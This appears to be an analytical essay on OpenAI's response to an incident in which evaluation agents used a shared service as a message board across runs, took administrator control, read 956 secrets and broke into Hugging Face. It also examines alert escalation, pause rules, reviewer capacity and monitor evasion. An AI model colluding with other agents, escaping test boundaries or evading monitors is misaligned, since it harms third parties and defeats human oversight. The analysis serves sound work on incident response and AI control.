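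Staff on one team, not a monitor, noticed agents using the message board in May. The June responders identified it too. Yet in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

On 5 July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials, blocked the weak points it had found and reported a flaw to the software's maker. It then restarted the evaluations, and agents were on the public internet again by just after midnight on 8 July. Some of these agents had trained while they had both a message board and internet access. The repairs closed the routes OpenAI knew about but did not change what the agents had learned to try.

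An organisation's log could record the July alert as a success, because people examined a correct flag and acted on it. They dealt with a damaged service, but the larger problem was that agents in separate runs were working together to get around their restrictions.

Even when people take a flag seriously, harm can continue if they need hours to act on it. The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account. One agent finished its assigned test three minutes before the shutdown began.

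That alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not the breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

### Why the June alert did not stop the evaluation

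People examined the June alert and seem to have understood much of it. The tool gave a specific reason for its flag, and the responders followed it up, tracing the activity to a particular evaluation. They worked out that the evaluation's agents were using a shared service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. A fuller explanation of the alert would have added little to what they found.

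Alert fatigue doesn't fit well either, at least in its simplest form, because they investigated the alert instead of dismissing it unread.

They may not have agreed on how serious their finding was. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an agent that probes a network can look as if it is just doing the test. Security teams have the same difficulty with benign triggers. In this case, however, the shared service was not one of the test's targets. A written severity rule could have made that distinction in advance, for example by rating any attempt to get past an isolated test's boundaries as high severity, whatever the agent's task.

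OpenAI is now developing such rules. Its proposed triggers for escalation include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. The June responders had seen signs of both.

It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the run. The on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which suggests that somebody else may have had the final say, but OpenAI does not say who. In its plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve a restart, and to specify which teams must take part in the response. These rules may have been unclear before, since the company lists them as improvements.

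This is an inference from the remedies, and companies often adopt every plausible fix after an embarrassing failure. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. The staff may have trusted the network controls to hold, or been reluctant to interrupt a colleague's work. They may also have seen dozens of similar alerts from hacking tests come to nothing.

Another explanation is that the investigation did not go far enough. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service on 26 June, the day before the alert, but OpenAI's account does not mention responders finding evidence of this until 5 July. If they had found it in June, they would presumably have taken the service offline then. In that case, staff understood the alert but not the situation that produced it. Both explanations can be true, since a higher severity rating might have led to a deeper investigation.

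The earlier threshold used p, the chance that a flag is correct. Here the port sweep had really happened, so p should instead be the chance that the activity would lead to serious harm if nobody intervened. A reviewer therefore couldn't decide whether to act just by checking that the flag was correct. If the chance of serious harm was 1%, stopping the run was worthwhile provided the harm would be more than 99 times as bad as the interruption. Interrupting a test for a day or two is a minor loss compared with stopping all training and use of the research model involved, which the company had to do a month later.

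The decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its hacking tests normally produce, so outsiders can't tell how unusual this one looked. Stopping one run might not have prevented the breach, because agents in several training and evaluation runs had used the message board. It would have given the responders more time to investigate, which may have been the main benefit.

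### Doubts about OpenAI's account

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. But its report is inconsistent about those signals. The alert of 27 June appears in the main text but not in the table of key events at the end. According to the main text, an alert from the company's monitoring systems exposed the unusual activity on 5 July, but according to the table, responders noticed it while recovering from an outage. Both versions could be true if the alert was about the outage. If so, agents with administrator control were discovered because they had overloaded the service, and agents that put less load on it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

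The table omits that people had examined an alert about this evaluation two weeks before the breach, which is probably the most useful fact in the report for anyone designing an escalation procedure.

Critics have also questioned how transparent OpenAI has been about related incidents. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the company's agents had secretly used a German wiki as a message board, and that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks.

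OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as an outlier caused by a rare and unexpected combination of events. Pistillo and colleagues place it in a series of incidents that began with AI systems running inside companies and involved all the leading developers. Both views have some merit. The combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and a shared message board may well have been rare. But Anthropic's models also got into real systems during cybersecurity tests, for a different reason, so a company that prepared only for the combination OpenAI faced would be taking a considerable risk.

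METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research carried out an outside assessment of the incident. OpenAI describes it as a review of the models' behaviour, so the company's own account remains the main evidence on the human decisions, including why staff let the evaluation continue in June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

### Pause unless the flag is false

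After the breach, OpenAI connected the monitors that read its models' reasoning to a system that alerts security and research staff, aiming to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Under a new rule for these alerts, the company expects the on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the flag is false.

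This settles most of the parts of an escalation procedure set out in the previous section.

| Part | OpenAI's rule as of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Severity level | A page for the most severe alerts; detailed severity levels still in development |
| Recipient | Safety, security and research teams |
| Deadline | 30 minutes after the page |
| Authority | Staff who receive the page may end the experiments |
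| Default if staff cannot decide | Pause |
| Default if nobody answers | Automatic shutdown of evaluations, still in development |

The two defaults at the bottom cover different failures. A responder who reads the alert and is still unsure should pause the agents. Until OpenAI finishes building the automatic shutdown, the agents will presumably keep running if the page goes to someone who is asleep.

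The word "conclusively" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. An agent's run can last many hours, so a responder could rarely read all of it in half an hour, and many honest investigations will end in a pause. A pause is reasonable for a test that can restart in the morning, but it could be expensive in a large training run. OpenAI has not published how often its monitors page anyone.

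The rule might not have changed the decision in June. The responders concluded that the port sweep was real but that the evaluation could continue anyway. Read literally, the new rule would have required a pause, because nobody had shown the flag to be false. But a responder could have called it a false positive because the activity came from an authorised hacking test. The rule will work only if the company defines false positives narrowly enough that responders can't dismiss a flag just because they know where the activity came from.

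The June alert also came from a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI describes the paging system when discussing the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Its planned wider escalation procedure covers automated monitoring in general and misbehaviour that employees notice themselves. If the company carries out this plan, an alert like June's and an observation like May's should both start the same process.

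In one case from September 2026, a monitor flagged the activity after 15 minutes and a person reviewed the flag three minutes later, but the activity stopped only after 2.5 hours. Almost nine-tenths of the total time passed after that review, whichever moment the 2.5 hours are counted from. A faster monitor could have saved 15 minutes at most, while better tools for stopping agents, or clearer authority to use them, might have saved two hours.

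OpenAI is building a tool that would let responders find and halt all evaluations of a certain type, or all those using a certain kind of agent, instead of searching for them one by one.

Blocking only the risky action is weaker against a determined agent. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents look for ways around a blocked action at machine speed. After one refusal, an agent may try 20 other requests before anybody reads the first flag. Blocking is still useful when an agent has made an honest mistake, but pausing the whole run is safer when the agent keeps trying to get around blocks.

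Anthropic has used a similar default in part of its training. It paused higher-risk practice environments for several weeks and had resumed most of the training by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were to stay paused until a person had reviewed them. Unlike OpenAI's rule, this default has no 30-minute deadline, but an environment does no harm while paused.

If a company penalises a model in training whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the misbehaviour, a problem that hospital alarms do not have. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier it put into these environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

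### Whether people could read faster in an emergency

Pistillo and colleagues consider a case in which one incident produces 5,000 flags. People reading 50 a week would need nearly two years to read them all. Meanwhile, the agents could go on causing damage and setting off more flags.

Pistillo and colleagues accept that individual reviewers, and the company as a whole, could plausibly work faster in an emergency, but they doubt that this would be enough.

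The reply is partly convincing. If each transcript takes half an hour to read, 50 transcripts take 25 hours, less than one person's working week. The figure therefore looks more like what researchers normally read than the most a company could manage. Reading 5,000 transcripts in a week at the same pace would take about 63 people. A large AI company could probably find them, although many would be new to the work. Software could also group flags with the same cause, as security teams do with duplicate alerts.

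A week may still be far too long. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and had finished breaking into Hugging Face by 13 July. People reading 50 transcripts a week would get through about 36 in five days. To read 5,000 in an eight-hour day, a company would need more than 300 people reading without a break.

The 100-week calculation assumes that the agents keep running while people work through the queue. But responders don't need to read every flag before they act. If they can halt every run of the same type after reading the first few flags, they can use the remaining transcripts to investigate, and a long queue is only an inconvenience. How quickly they can decide on a pause therefore matters more than how quickly they can clear the backlog.

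Somebody also has to notice the surge. Anthropic's monitors already raise about 100,000 flags a week, so the extra 5,000 in the example would add only 5%, which staff could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Those flags would overwhelm reviewers only if they got past the filter. If the filter removed most of them, reviewers might have a normal workload during a serious incident.

Slow human review may also lead companies to automate more of it. Pistillo and colleagues expect pressure to let AI agents close flags or shut down jobs themselves. There is already considerable pressure to reduce waiting. According to Anthropic figures they cite, Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately the flags that AI resolves without human review, including their share of all flags and how long the underlying problems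 take to fix.

Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. These figures cover only the transcripts that people read, and they measure the time until review. The time until somebody fixes the problem can be much longer, as the September case shows.

### What the companies have not measured

No AI company seems to have published an override rate for flags about its own agents, or a test of the people who review those flags. We therefore don't know whether Anthropic's reviewers act on five or 45 of their 50 weekly transcripts, or whether they are right to. The hospital studies showed that an override rate would not be enough by itself.

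They have tested their monitors much more thoroughly. Anthropic's August report has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring. OpenAI's result for its new monitor on the July incident also concerns software, as do the tests with planted cases described earlier. Yet in June the software raised a correct alert, and the decision to carry on was human.

The blind rechecks of dismissed flags described earlier would take Anthropic little time. Five a week would be 260 a year. If 5% of the dismissals were wrong, a careful second reader would find about 13 errors. The company would also need to read a sample of the flags that the filter had removed.

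We can't estimate how often people override flags by counting the incidents that companies have described, because companies mostly publish these after something has gone wrong. The published incidents include flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed, flags that never reached a reviewer and flags that led to a shutdown. Public reports would rarely include a correct flag that somebody handled well, or a wrongly dismissed flag whose consequences nobody noticed.

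Outside reviewers have so far had little opportunity to check what happened to the flags. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the part of the August report that covers monitoring. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they did not independently examine the flags or the decisions reviewers made about them, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks.

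In its September measurements, Anthropic says it plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how well people oversee the agents. With that access, they could also judge a random sample of dismissed flags for themselves.
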